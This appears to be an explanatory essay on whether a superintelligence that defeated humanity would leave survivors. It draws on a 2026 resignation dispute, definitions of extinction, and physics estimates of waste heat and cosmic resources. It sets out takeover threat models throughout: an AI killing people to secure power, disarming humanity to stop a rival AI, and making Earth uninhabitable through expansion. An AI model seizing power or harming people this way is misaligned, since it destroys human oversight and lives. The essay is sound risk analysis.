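# Would a superintelligence that defeated humanity leave survivors? The case for extinction and the case against

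## Takeover, collapse and extinction as different outcomes

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Researchers have argued for years about what would happen to people if such a system were misaligned, meaning that its aims went seriously against what its developers intended, and it then won a struggle with humanity for control. It might kill everyone, leave scattered survivors of a ruined society, or let most people go on living with no say over anything that mattered. All three outcomes are conditional on humanity's defeat, so a person can think defeat very unlikely and still hold a firm view of what would follow it.

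### The dispute of September 2026

Public discussion tends to treat these outcomes as one. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years on the pretraining of AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call that work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

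Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's aims match its developers' intentions), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. In the rest of the post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

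In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it for good, and that "if that happens then most people could die". Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September. He led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*.

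Hubinger and Christiano made different claims. Hubinger gave the probability of an event that leaves nobody alive. His figure combines the chances that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, that it takes over, and that it then kills everyone, but he did not say how much each contributes. Someone who thinks takeover is 12 percent likely, and extinction 90 percent likely after it, arrives at just under 11 percent. So does someone who thinks takeover is 40 percent likely and extinction 27 percent likely after it, though the two disagree sharply about what a victorious AI would do. Christiano's statement does not use the word "extinction". It says only that most people *could* die after a loss of control, which is compatible with three billion survivors. The odds in his footnote (4 percent over one year, 15 percent over three) are odds of losing control.

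The press mostly missed the difference between these outcomes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, named Christiano among the pioneers who had backed a warning of extinction. The headline fits Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, much better. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he accepted a figure much like Hubinger's for AI killing all humans when BBC Newsnight put it to him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, found Hubinger's estimate close to that of a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, but the respondents had given odds on extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", which is a broader category. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's estimate with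 one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly", which would also describe many futures in which people survive.

Researchers who estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom, do not all mean the same outcome. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, criticises the term "existential risk" for the same ambiguity, and he gave Hubinger credit for at least writing "kill all humans". Lambert considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

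### Four outcomes and their definitions

An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power against the will of humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, narrows this definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, although he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He excludes cases where some human group controls the AIs, which would be a human coup, and cases where the AIs bought their power from people in deals that they largely honour. He also excludes worlds in which digital descendants of humanity, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of power. The definition doesn't require any deaths, so a takeover in which nobody dies is logically possible, though perhaps unlikely.

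*Disempowerment* means that humans live on without a say over the future. Every takeover that leaves survivors disempowers them, but people could also drift into this condition without a fight. Speaking to NDTV, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, contrasted a slow loss of control, in which people hand over one operation of civilisation after another and their own abilities waste away, with a fast one, in which machines judge humans a threat and annihilate them. The slow version is often called enfeeblement. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions it alongside speculation that AIs might keep humans as pets or bioengineer them into something new.

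*Collapse with survival* means mass death and the loss of organised society, with enough people left alive to continue the species.

*Extinction* means that every human dies. Greenblatt applies the term only if the takeover causes the death of every human in the universe within 300 years. He excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something no longer human. He also does not count it as survival if the AI later simulates human-like beings with no real descent from people now living.

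His definition of death includes more than biological death. It also covers any change made to a person without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying, or that turns them into somebody extremely different. Uploading, in which the AI scans a person's brain and runs it as software, counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection.

### How one outcome changes category

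These clauses can change how an outcome is classified. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. Suppose the shelter holds 3,000 people and everyone else is dead. Humanity would not be extinct in the ordinary sense of the word. But some forecasting surveys define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so their respondents would have to call this extinction from the first day.

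Suppose the AI loses interest and the shelter fails. Greenblatt counts this as extinction if it happens in year 250 but not if it happens in year 350, because the 300 years have passed by then. Nobody is alive in year 400 in either case. The survey respondent already counted the scenario as extinction before the shelter failed.

Other cases depend on what counts as killing. If an AI hurt nobody and gave everyone a normal lifespan but prevented all further births, the last human would die in a little over a century. Greenblatt's definition would count this as extinction, since the takeover caused it and it happened within the definition's time limit. But a commenter on Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimating how many people an AI would kill, excluded cases in which it lets people live out their lives but does not let civilisation continue after them, so by that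 count this AI would have killed no one.

If the AI rewired every brain on Earth so that people adored it, a census would still count eight billion people, all of them disempowered. Greenblatt would consider all of them dead and would therefore classify the outcome as extinction.

Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, also defines death broadly, but draws the line between death and survival in a different place. He thinks it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he seems to regard this as something that happens after they die, and groups it with "exotic afterlives". So when Soares says that everyone dies and someone else says that a few people probably survive as scans in an alien archive, they may be predicting the same events.

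### Three stages and three causes of death

A war between humanity and a superintelligence, together with its aftermath, divides into three stages. In the first, the two sides are fighting and humans could still stop the AI. In the second, the AI has the upper hand but is not secure, because people might revolt, sabotage its machines or build a rival. In the third, no human can threaten the AI, and it begins a long expansion, building more factories, power plants and computers on Earth and then in space.

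Greenblatt names three reasons why people might die, and they fall unevenly across this timeline.

*Killing to win or to keep power* happens during the fight or in the insecure period after it. Mass killing may raise an AI's chance of success. Greenblatt also includes deaths from failed attempts, such as a pandemic released by a weaker AI that never takes power. An AI that has gained the advantage but not total dominance may still benefit from exterminating most people. One motive, according to Soares, is that humanity could build a second superintelligence, which might be a real problem for the first. But an AI that still needs human allies for a transitional period has a reason to kill fewer people.

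*Industrial expansion* kills people in the last stage, even if the AI doesn't want anyone dead. The AI makes Earth uninhabitable by boiling the oceans with waste heat, stripping the biosphere for energy and material, or taking the planet apart.

*An active wish to kill people*, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, is not tied to any particular stage, though an AI with such a wish would be freest to act on it once its position was secure. Greenblatt considers such a wish unlikely but not negligible. Humans feature heavily in the data and tasks developers use to train AI, so an AI might come out of training with odd preferences about humans in particular.

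A real war would be less orderly than these stages. Christiano, commenting under Soares's post, thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was conflict among the AIs, which would still be fighting each other after humanity had lost. A few days' head start makes almost no difference to what the AIs can gain as a group, but it may decide which of them gets the larger share. An AI competing for that share would not slow down to spare people in its way.

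The stages are still worth separating, because a motive for mercy that works in one may fail in another. Greenblatt argues that an extremely small desire to keep humans alive could be enough to prevent most of the deaths from expansion, when the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He doubts that so small a desire would prevent many deaths in the fight, when sparing people might cause the AI to lose.

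On this timeline, collapse with survival is a natural result of the fight, but it may not be the final outcome. People who survive the war must still survive the period when the AI is insecure, and then its expansion. They last only if the AI spares them, builds around them, or does not seek to expand. Many scenarios that begin as collapse would therefore end as extinction or disempowerment.

### Whether the difference matters

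Greenblatt writes that people should act in much the same way whether a takeover would have a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of leading to extinction, because even the survivors would be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be much worse. In a comment on Soares's post, he said he hoped that nobody's concern about AI depended on whether a takeover would lead to extinction.

Christiano said he had thought little about the question for two reasons. He considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation as well as about whether people literally die. Even so, he has for years distinguished AI takeover from mass death. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a set of diagrams of estimates he gave in 2023, gives separate probabilities for an AI takeover and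 for the death of most humans, and a good part of the second comes from causes other than takeover.

Soares went furthest in dismissing the difference between extinction and survival on a small scale. He declined to argue confidently that humanity would not end up with a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo, because he thinks it hardly matters whether it does. He cares about who gets all the matter and energy that an AI could eventually reach in space, and what they do with it. By that measure, an AI that takes everything except one planet has destroyed nearly all of what was at stake. A parent who wants her children to grow up would care mostly about whether the takeover kills people.

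Another participant in the thread argued that this difference in values made Yudkowsky's message dishonest if it was false. The commenter said that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die. If that is false, the commenter argued, he was using people's fear of death to win support for preventing a loss that matters more to him. The commenter added that climate activists likewise should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

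Soares rejected the charge, saying that his post dealt only with an AI utterly indifferent to humans and that he had marked whether a real AI would care as a separate question. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, though he thought confinement improbable. He also disputed that many people care mainly about themselves and their loved ones. He guessed that those who say they do would find on reflection that they were mistaken.

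This is a fair defence of the post, but a weaker one of the public campaign, where the conditions tend to be left out. The goal of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, on the grounds that nothing less will stop misaligned systems from "destroying humanity". A listener will take those words to mean that everybody dies. One reader of the 2023 thread had made the same assumption, believing that extinction made up more than 90% of what people in the field expected from an unaligned AI. The reader was surprised to find so many of them doubting it, and no longer knew what "P(doom)" referred to.

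The distinction has some practical use even on Greenblatt's view. Failed takeover attempts could kill a great many people before any AI succeeds, and he notes that some measures could reduce those deaths even if they did nothing to prevent an eventual takeover. Someone who cares only about the long-run future would see little point in such measures.

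## Why a superintelligence that does not care about humans would kill them

Industrial expansion is the only one of Greenblatt's three causes of death that requires neither a fight nor ill will, and the best-known argument that a victorious AI would leave nobody alive is based on it. Soares presented the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he and Yudkowsky made it for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares summarized it in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), saying that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

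### The argument from indifference

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. More matter and energy help with almost any aim.
2. An AI that has defeated humanity can take as much of both as its machines can reach.
3. Humans can live only in a narrow range of temperatures, with air they can breathe and food that depends on sunlight.
4. Industry on a large enough scale will push Earth outside that range unless somebody takes care that it doesn't.
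5. An AI that gives no weight to human survival has no reason to take that care.

The AI's expansion therefore kills everyone. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The line draws attention to human bodies, but their habitat is worth far more to an AI. The chemical energy in eight billion human bodies is less than the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight in a minute.

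The first step is often called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to fill the galaxy with statues both do better with more computers and more electricity. One objection is that some goals have a limit, so an AI might use a few gigawatts and stop.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep seeking resources. If OpenAI built an AI that only wanted to live in the woods on a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a tireless servant. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred strange preferences, there is probably at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy.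 He also points to the chess program Stockfish, which has no passion for pawns but fights for every one because that is part of being good at winning.

The chess example is the weakest of these. Stockfish plays tenaciously, but it does nothing to acquire more electricity. The argument from a hundred preferences is better, since one open-ended preference is enough to give an AI a use for more resources. But if training produces a hundred odd preferences, one of them might concern humans, and then the AI would not be indifferent.

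The argument doesn't need a single AI in charge. One commenter on Soares's post objected that the argument seemed to assume one. Another replied that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

The argument depends most on the fifth step. An indifferent AI might keep Earth cool for its own computers, but conditions that suited its machines would suit people only by coincidence. For example, the oxygen that people breathe corrodes metal.

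People who doubt that a takeover would end in extinction often accept this reasoning, given its assumptions. Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die, but he agrees in his Redwood Research notes that everyone would die if the AIs held effectively all power and had no wish or outside incentive to keep humans alive.

So the conclusion depends on complete indifference, which Soares told his critics his post assumes and does not establish. He and Yudkowsky do believe that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their book, lists this as one of two central points, along with the claim that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The supplement answers "Not in the way that matters" to the question of whether AIs would care at least a little. Whether that is right is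 a separate dispute, because the argument here covers only an AI that gives humans exactly zero weight, and not one with even a faint preference for living humans.

### Waste heat from an expanding industry

The book includes a story about an AI called Sable. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the story ends with fusion plants multiplying until Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. The Spectator's review adds that the generators copy themselves every hour. The physics behind this scenario is simple enough to check.

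Nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes the waste heat from computing as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computation. Better chips would let an AI do more computation per watt, but each watt would warm the planet just as much.

Humanity uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, or about 1.7 × 10^17 watts in all. Earth reflects about 30 percent of this and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 watts, which is about 6,000 times human energy use. Twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so an industry that started at today's energy use would match the Sun's heating of Earth between its twelfth and thirteenth doubling.

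A planet cools by radiating heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *f* of absorbed sunlight, and the atmosphere does not otherwise change, the average surface temperature rises from about 288 kelvin (15 °C) to about 288 × (1 + *f*)^¼ kelvin.

| Doublings from today | Power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
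| 0 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 7 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 2% | 1.5 °C |
| 10 | 2 × 10^16 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 11 | 4 × 10^16 | 34% | 22 °C |
| 12 | 8 × 10^16 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 137% | 69 °C |

The true figures would be higher, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Seven doublings would add slightly more heat than a doubling of carbon dioxide, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3 °C. Somewhere past the tenth doubling, water vapour might trap so much heat that the oceans would eventually evaporate.

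People would die well before that. A human body can't shed its heat once the wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) stays above about 35 °C, and even a healthy adult resting in the shade dies within hours. With 12 °C of warming, many of the places where people now live would exceed that limit in hot weather, and harvests would have failed earlier. Some people could survive for a while in cooled shelters, but only if the AI left them electricity.

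The oceans would boil at a later stage because water heats slowly. Even with as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight, evaporating them would take about a thousand years. The air and the top layer of the sea would warm in only a few years.

How long the doublings take depends on the technology. At 2 percent a year, roughly the pace at which human energy use has grown in recent decades, twelve or thirteen doublings take more than four centuries. They would take about twelve years if the AI's industry doubled every year, and about half a day if it doubled every hour, as in the story. An AI that began with a thousandth of humanity's present power supply would need only ten more doublings.

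In this calculation, almost all the heat comes from the last few doublings, so whether people survive it depends on when growth on Earth stops. An AI that moved its industry off the planet after the sixth doubling would leave Earth a degree or two warmer, which people would survive.

How much an AI's energy use heats the Earth also depends on the source. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because they mostly convert sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Lethal heating needs fission, fusion, or power beamed down from space. The deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would supply 1.2 × 10^17 watts for millions of years. An AI that relied on solar power would instead kill people by covering farmland and shading crops. In The Spectator's summary of the book, solar cells darken the sky and crops fail before the oceans boil.

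### The energy in living things

Soares gives more prominence to another resource, the energy stored in the biosphere. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years.

His memory was roughly right for land. By the usual estimate, plants contain some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, about 80 percent of the total in living things, and nearly all of them grow on land. That corresponds to about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, which would release about 1.7 × 10^22 joules if burned. This is about 115 million joules per square metre of land, or about seven times the roughly 16 million that sunlight brings to the ground on an average day. The ratio would be several times higher for a rainforest, and it falls to about two if the average includes the oceans,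 where there is very little to burn.

The total would cover humanity's present energy use for about thirty years, so it might be a useful boost to an AI with an industry the size of ours. It would be tiny to an AI collecting energy on a much larger scale, since it equals less than two days of the sunlight that Earth absorbs and the Sun radiates as much in less than fifty millionths of a second. In a comment under the post, Christiano calls the gain from burning it a rounding error compared with the time an AI would save by industrialising without keeping Earth livable.

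Soares answers that the AI can harvest both the biosphere and the Sun, so comparing them is a mistake. A forest is worth harvesting if it contains more energy than it takes to collect, a condition human loggers already meet. When one commenter objected that burning the biosphere would be unsustainable, another pointed out that the AI could burn it first and then put solar panels on the cleared land.

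### The danger of a rival superintelligence

Soares thinks a superintelligence would have more than one sufficient reason to kill humans. Even if it wanted nothing from Earth, the risk that humans might build a second superintelligence would be reason enough. The AI could try to watch everyone, but the people it watched would be trying to defeat it, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier.

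One commenter replied that guarding humans would take few resources. Several superintelligent police for every living person would use little energy compared with what is in that person's food, and they would use the same robots and software that the AI had everywhere else. Another commenter doubted that humans could compete without help from other powerful AIs, and thought a secure superintelligence should worry more about whether the successors it builds will share its goals. Someone fairly answered that it could have to worry about both humans and its successors.

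A third commenter suggested that the AI could destroy human technology and leave the humans, who would not be able to build another superintelligence soon without it. As the commenter admitted, most of the world's eight billion people depend on global supply chains, so a large part of them would starve. But others would survive, and destroying the technology would remove the threat of a rival almost as well as extinction would, because advanced AI needs chip factories and data centres, which are large, few and easy to find.

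The rival argument therefore gives an AI a strong reason to disarm humanity, but a weaker one to hunt down the survivors in the last villages. The argument is strongest while the AI is still vulnerable and can't spare the resources to guard them.

An AI that was completely indifferent to humans would still kill everyone if that took slightly fewer resources than guarding them, even if guarding them took very few. The commenter's figures matter only for an AI with some reason, perhaps a very small one, to prefer that people stay alive.

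### Cows, horses and ants

People who expect an AI to leave humanity alone often point to how humans treat weaker animals. More than a billion cows are alive, for example, even though they are helpless against us. Soares replies that we keep cows because we can't yet turn a cow's raw materials into something more useful than a cow. He thinks the number of cows might fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

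This already happened to horses when cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by nearly 90% between about 1920 and 1960. Soares says the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around.

The horse example illustrates well what happens to a population that has lost its economic use, but it can't show what complete indifference would do, because humans were never completely indifferent to horses. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, one contributor similarly argues that people care a little about what actual cows want, and kill them because doing so helps with some other goal by more than a trivial amount. Soares could accept all of this. He agrees that an AI that enjoyed having humans around wouldn't kill them, but he objects that nobody knows how to build one.

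Ants are a closer test of indifference, since most people give them no thought. Builders pave over anthills without malice, which fits the argument. But ants still thrive, because we are not powerful enough, or not greedy enough, to change their whole habitat. Human industry takes up only part of the land, and ants can live in the rest, including cracks in the pavement. Animals confined to one valley or island have fared much worse. Whether humans would fare like ants or like these animals depends on how far the AI's industry spreads, and after ten doublings it would leave humans nowhere to live.

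### Expansion into space instead

Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and in some ways a bad place for machines. It has rain, mud and strong gravity, while the asteroids offer similar metals without them. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone and get its resources from the rest of the solar system.

Yudkowsky's reply uses the example of a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. An AI that left a gap for Earth would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light, which is the correct figure for the share that falls on Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. If he did spend $77 on something, it would be because he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would explain very little.

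The analogy is sound for the narrow purpose Yudkowsky gives it, because wealth makes generosity easier but doesn't supply a motive for it. How much an AI would give up by sparing humanity is a separate question from whether it might have a motive to do so.

The solar system contains enough matter for a Dyson sphere. Mercury, Venus and Mars together would make a solid shell between two and three centimetres thick at the distance of Mercury's orbit, and a swarm of thin collectors would need far less. One commenter on Soares's post called the Dyson sphere nonsense, arguing that the solar system doesn't contain enough accessible material, and nobody knows how long it would take to dismantle planets.

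Soares says that Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, but it might not. A sphere inside Earth's orbit would have to get rid of the energy it collected, and if it radiated that energy evenly in all directions, about as much power would reach Earth as before, but as infrared. The surface would still go dark, and plants can't grow on infrared, so anyone without an artificial source of food would starve. Christiano thinks the damage rapid industrialisation would do to Earth's climate is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, and a much more important one.

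An AI could use both Earth and space. Its first factories, power stations and launch sites would be on Earth, and building more of them there would be the quickest way to get a large industry into orbit. The objection is strongest against the waste-heat scenario, since an AI that found it better to build in space early on might stop building on Earth after its industry had doubled a few times, before the waste heat became lethal. The survivors' lives would still depend on the AI never taking the sunlight that reaches Earth.

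### Whether the technology is possible

The fastest scenarios rely on tiny machines that build copies of themselves. Another of Soares's commenters thought no amount of intelligence could produce "dry" nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines that work outside water. He expected a long and destructive turf war between humans and a barely superhuman AI, which would cripple civilisation without ending it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, noted in its 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that there was no consensus on whether building things atom by atom was feasible.

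Yudkowsky and Soares answer with examples from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the book's supplement, describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. The algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble whatever protein their genetic instructions specify. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution can improve a design only by small steps, each useful in itself, and that it works mostly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape. An engineer who could plan ahead and use stronger materials should be able to do better.

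Algae prove that microscopic self-copying factories can exist, but not that such factories can grow without limit. An algal bloom stops when it runs short of light or nutrients, and algae can't run a fusion reactor. A superintelligence would also have to solve those problems, and the existence of algae is little evidence of how hard they are.

The argument from indifference does not depend on nanotechnology, however. Ordinary robots that build power stations and more robots would also double their output, only more slowly, and fission reactors already exist. Slower technology would change the timing. If an AI's industry grew by 2 percent a year from the present human level, it would reach its tenth doubling after about 350 years. If people then died out from the heat, Greenblatt's definition would not count it as extinction, because his limit is 300 years.

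## What it would cost a superintelligence to keep humans alive

How much an AI would give up by sparing humanity matters only if it gives some weight to human survival. People who expect survivors after a takeover usually begin by pointing out how little it would give up. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano urged Soares to discuss the question in numbers, and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth.

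Both figures are shares of all the matter and energy the AI could eventually reach in space. Neither man shows a full calculation, but published figures on the expansion of the universe are enough to check their numbers.

### What a delay costs

Keeping humans alive would mainly slow a superintelligence down. Feeding and housing eight billion people would take very little of the solar system's resources. But to keep Earth livable while it built up its industry, the AI would have to limit its waste heat or move its factories off the planet sooner than was convenient, and its expansion into space would start later. Christiano guesses the delay would be "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

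A late start costs resources because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Every year some distant galaxies pass the point after which nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, could ever arrive. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a scale that leaves out the stretching of space, the radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius lost:

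3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

Each year of delay in expanding into space puts about three galaxies out of reach, or roughly one part in five billion of the total. Ord (2020) argued in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and that a loss this small gives a spacefaring humanity little reason to hurry. The same reasoning applies to an AI that cares about its long-run total.

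| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 44 trillion |
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Christiano's range corresponds to delays of two days to five years, so his guess of a month falls well inside it. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth looks generous, since a year's delay would amount to only a fifth of that.

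The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that this is not settled, and that a different model would need a new analysis. If the AI's probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light instead of close to it, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but each year of delay would still put nearly the same fraction of that matter out of reach.

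The length of the delay is harder to estimate. If sparing Earth set the AI's industry back by one doubling, the delay would equal the industry's doubling time, whether that was an hour or a year. Faster growth would mean a shorter delay, which is presumably why Christiano thinks that MIRI's picture of very rapid growth implies a delay of hours or days. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact length, because even if an estimate of a month were too low by a factor of a thousand, the AI would lose only one part in 60 million.

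Guarding people would also take resources, since survivors might cause trouble. Christiano estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. The estimate assumes the AI has already won and is secure.

### Earth, shelters and digital copies

Greenblatt ranks several ways of keeping humans alive by the share of a superintelligence's resources they would take. Preserving Earth itself, without catastrophic damage to the environment, would take the most, though he thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth. Moving people into shelters and letting the oceans boil would take less. Scanning their brains and keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth, or less. At the rate in the table, a delay of just under two days would lose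 a trillionth of the resources, and the superintelligence would have to round everyone up and scan them within that time, before they died.

A superintelligence that kept humans alive would incur almost all of its losses at the beginning, by delaying its expansion into space. A month's delay would put at least 17 billion stars out of reach. By Ord's figures, the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so giving humanity one star forever would use at most one part in 10^21 of the total. An AI that had already accepted the delay would therefore gain practically nothing by killing the survivors later.

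An AI with an extremely weak wish to keep humans alive might choose whichever option used the fewest resources, so the small amounts involved are less reassuring than they seem. It could spend a trillionth of its resources on keeping a copy of everyone and still have caused extinction by Greenblatt's definition, if everyone it scanned would have objected.

### The sunlight example

The price that Yudkowsky worked out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is for something narrower, the light an AI would give up by leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson sphere. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, catches a disc of π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

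*R*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10^6 m)² / 4(1.5 × 10^11 m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Multiplied by Arnault's $170 billion, this gives the $77 that Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send you.

Leaving a real gap in the shell of solar collectors would be harder than the $77 figure implies. Because the Sun is so wide, a hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across to let the Sun's whole disc shine on Earth. About 30,000 times as much light would escape through the hole as reaches Earth, and the AI would need more collectors farther out to catch the rest. The hole would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. These demands would still be small for an AI that controls a star, but they make $77 a minimum.

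Most of the objections were about Arnault. One commenter pointed out that he has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put his giving at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* said that an earlier version of the example used Bill Gates and addressed this point by saying that Gates gives away a lot of money, but for his own purposes, and he still won't give it to you.

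A better objection is that Arnault can't give $77 to everyone, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion people, but humanity needs only one Earth. The commenter who raised this thought Arnault probably would spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. The reply was an imagined speech by a future AI, GPT-100, which asks why it should favour humans over all its other predecessors. If it gives them an Earth, the GPT-99s will want one too. Someone answered that humans differ from the other predecessors because they started the process.

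Another commenter changed the analogy so that Arnault seizes a company you founded, which made $77 a year, and builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year. You then ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, but admitted that this proves nothing about a superintelligence. This version is fairer, because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, but it also makes the answer depend even more on Arnault's sympathy.

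Yudkowsky clarified that he had never meant to suggest that Arnault does no good in the world. He was replying to "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible and often cite the size of the solar system as a reason not to worry. He answered that its size would not help humans if the AI did not care about them, and that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth.

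Yudkowsky's argument rebuts the accelerationists but not Christiano, who agrees that an AI needs some reason to spare people and thinks it may well have one. Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky had written thousands of words about a weak argument and ignored this stronger one. His defenders replied that refuting one bad argument at a time is legitimate. It is, but the essay's title leads readers to expect a prediction about what superintelligences will do.

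### Why Earth is expensive at first

A trillionth of the long-run total and $77 out of $170 billion are shares of very different totals. Ord gives the power available to a civilisation at each stage of its growth, and dividing the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth by each of his figures gives its share at that stage.

| What the AI controls | Power available (watts) | Earth's sunlight as a share |
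|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10^17 | All of it |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 1 in 2 billion |
| The galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 1 in 2 × 10^20 |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 1 in 2 × 10^29 |

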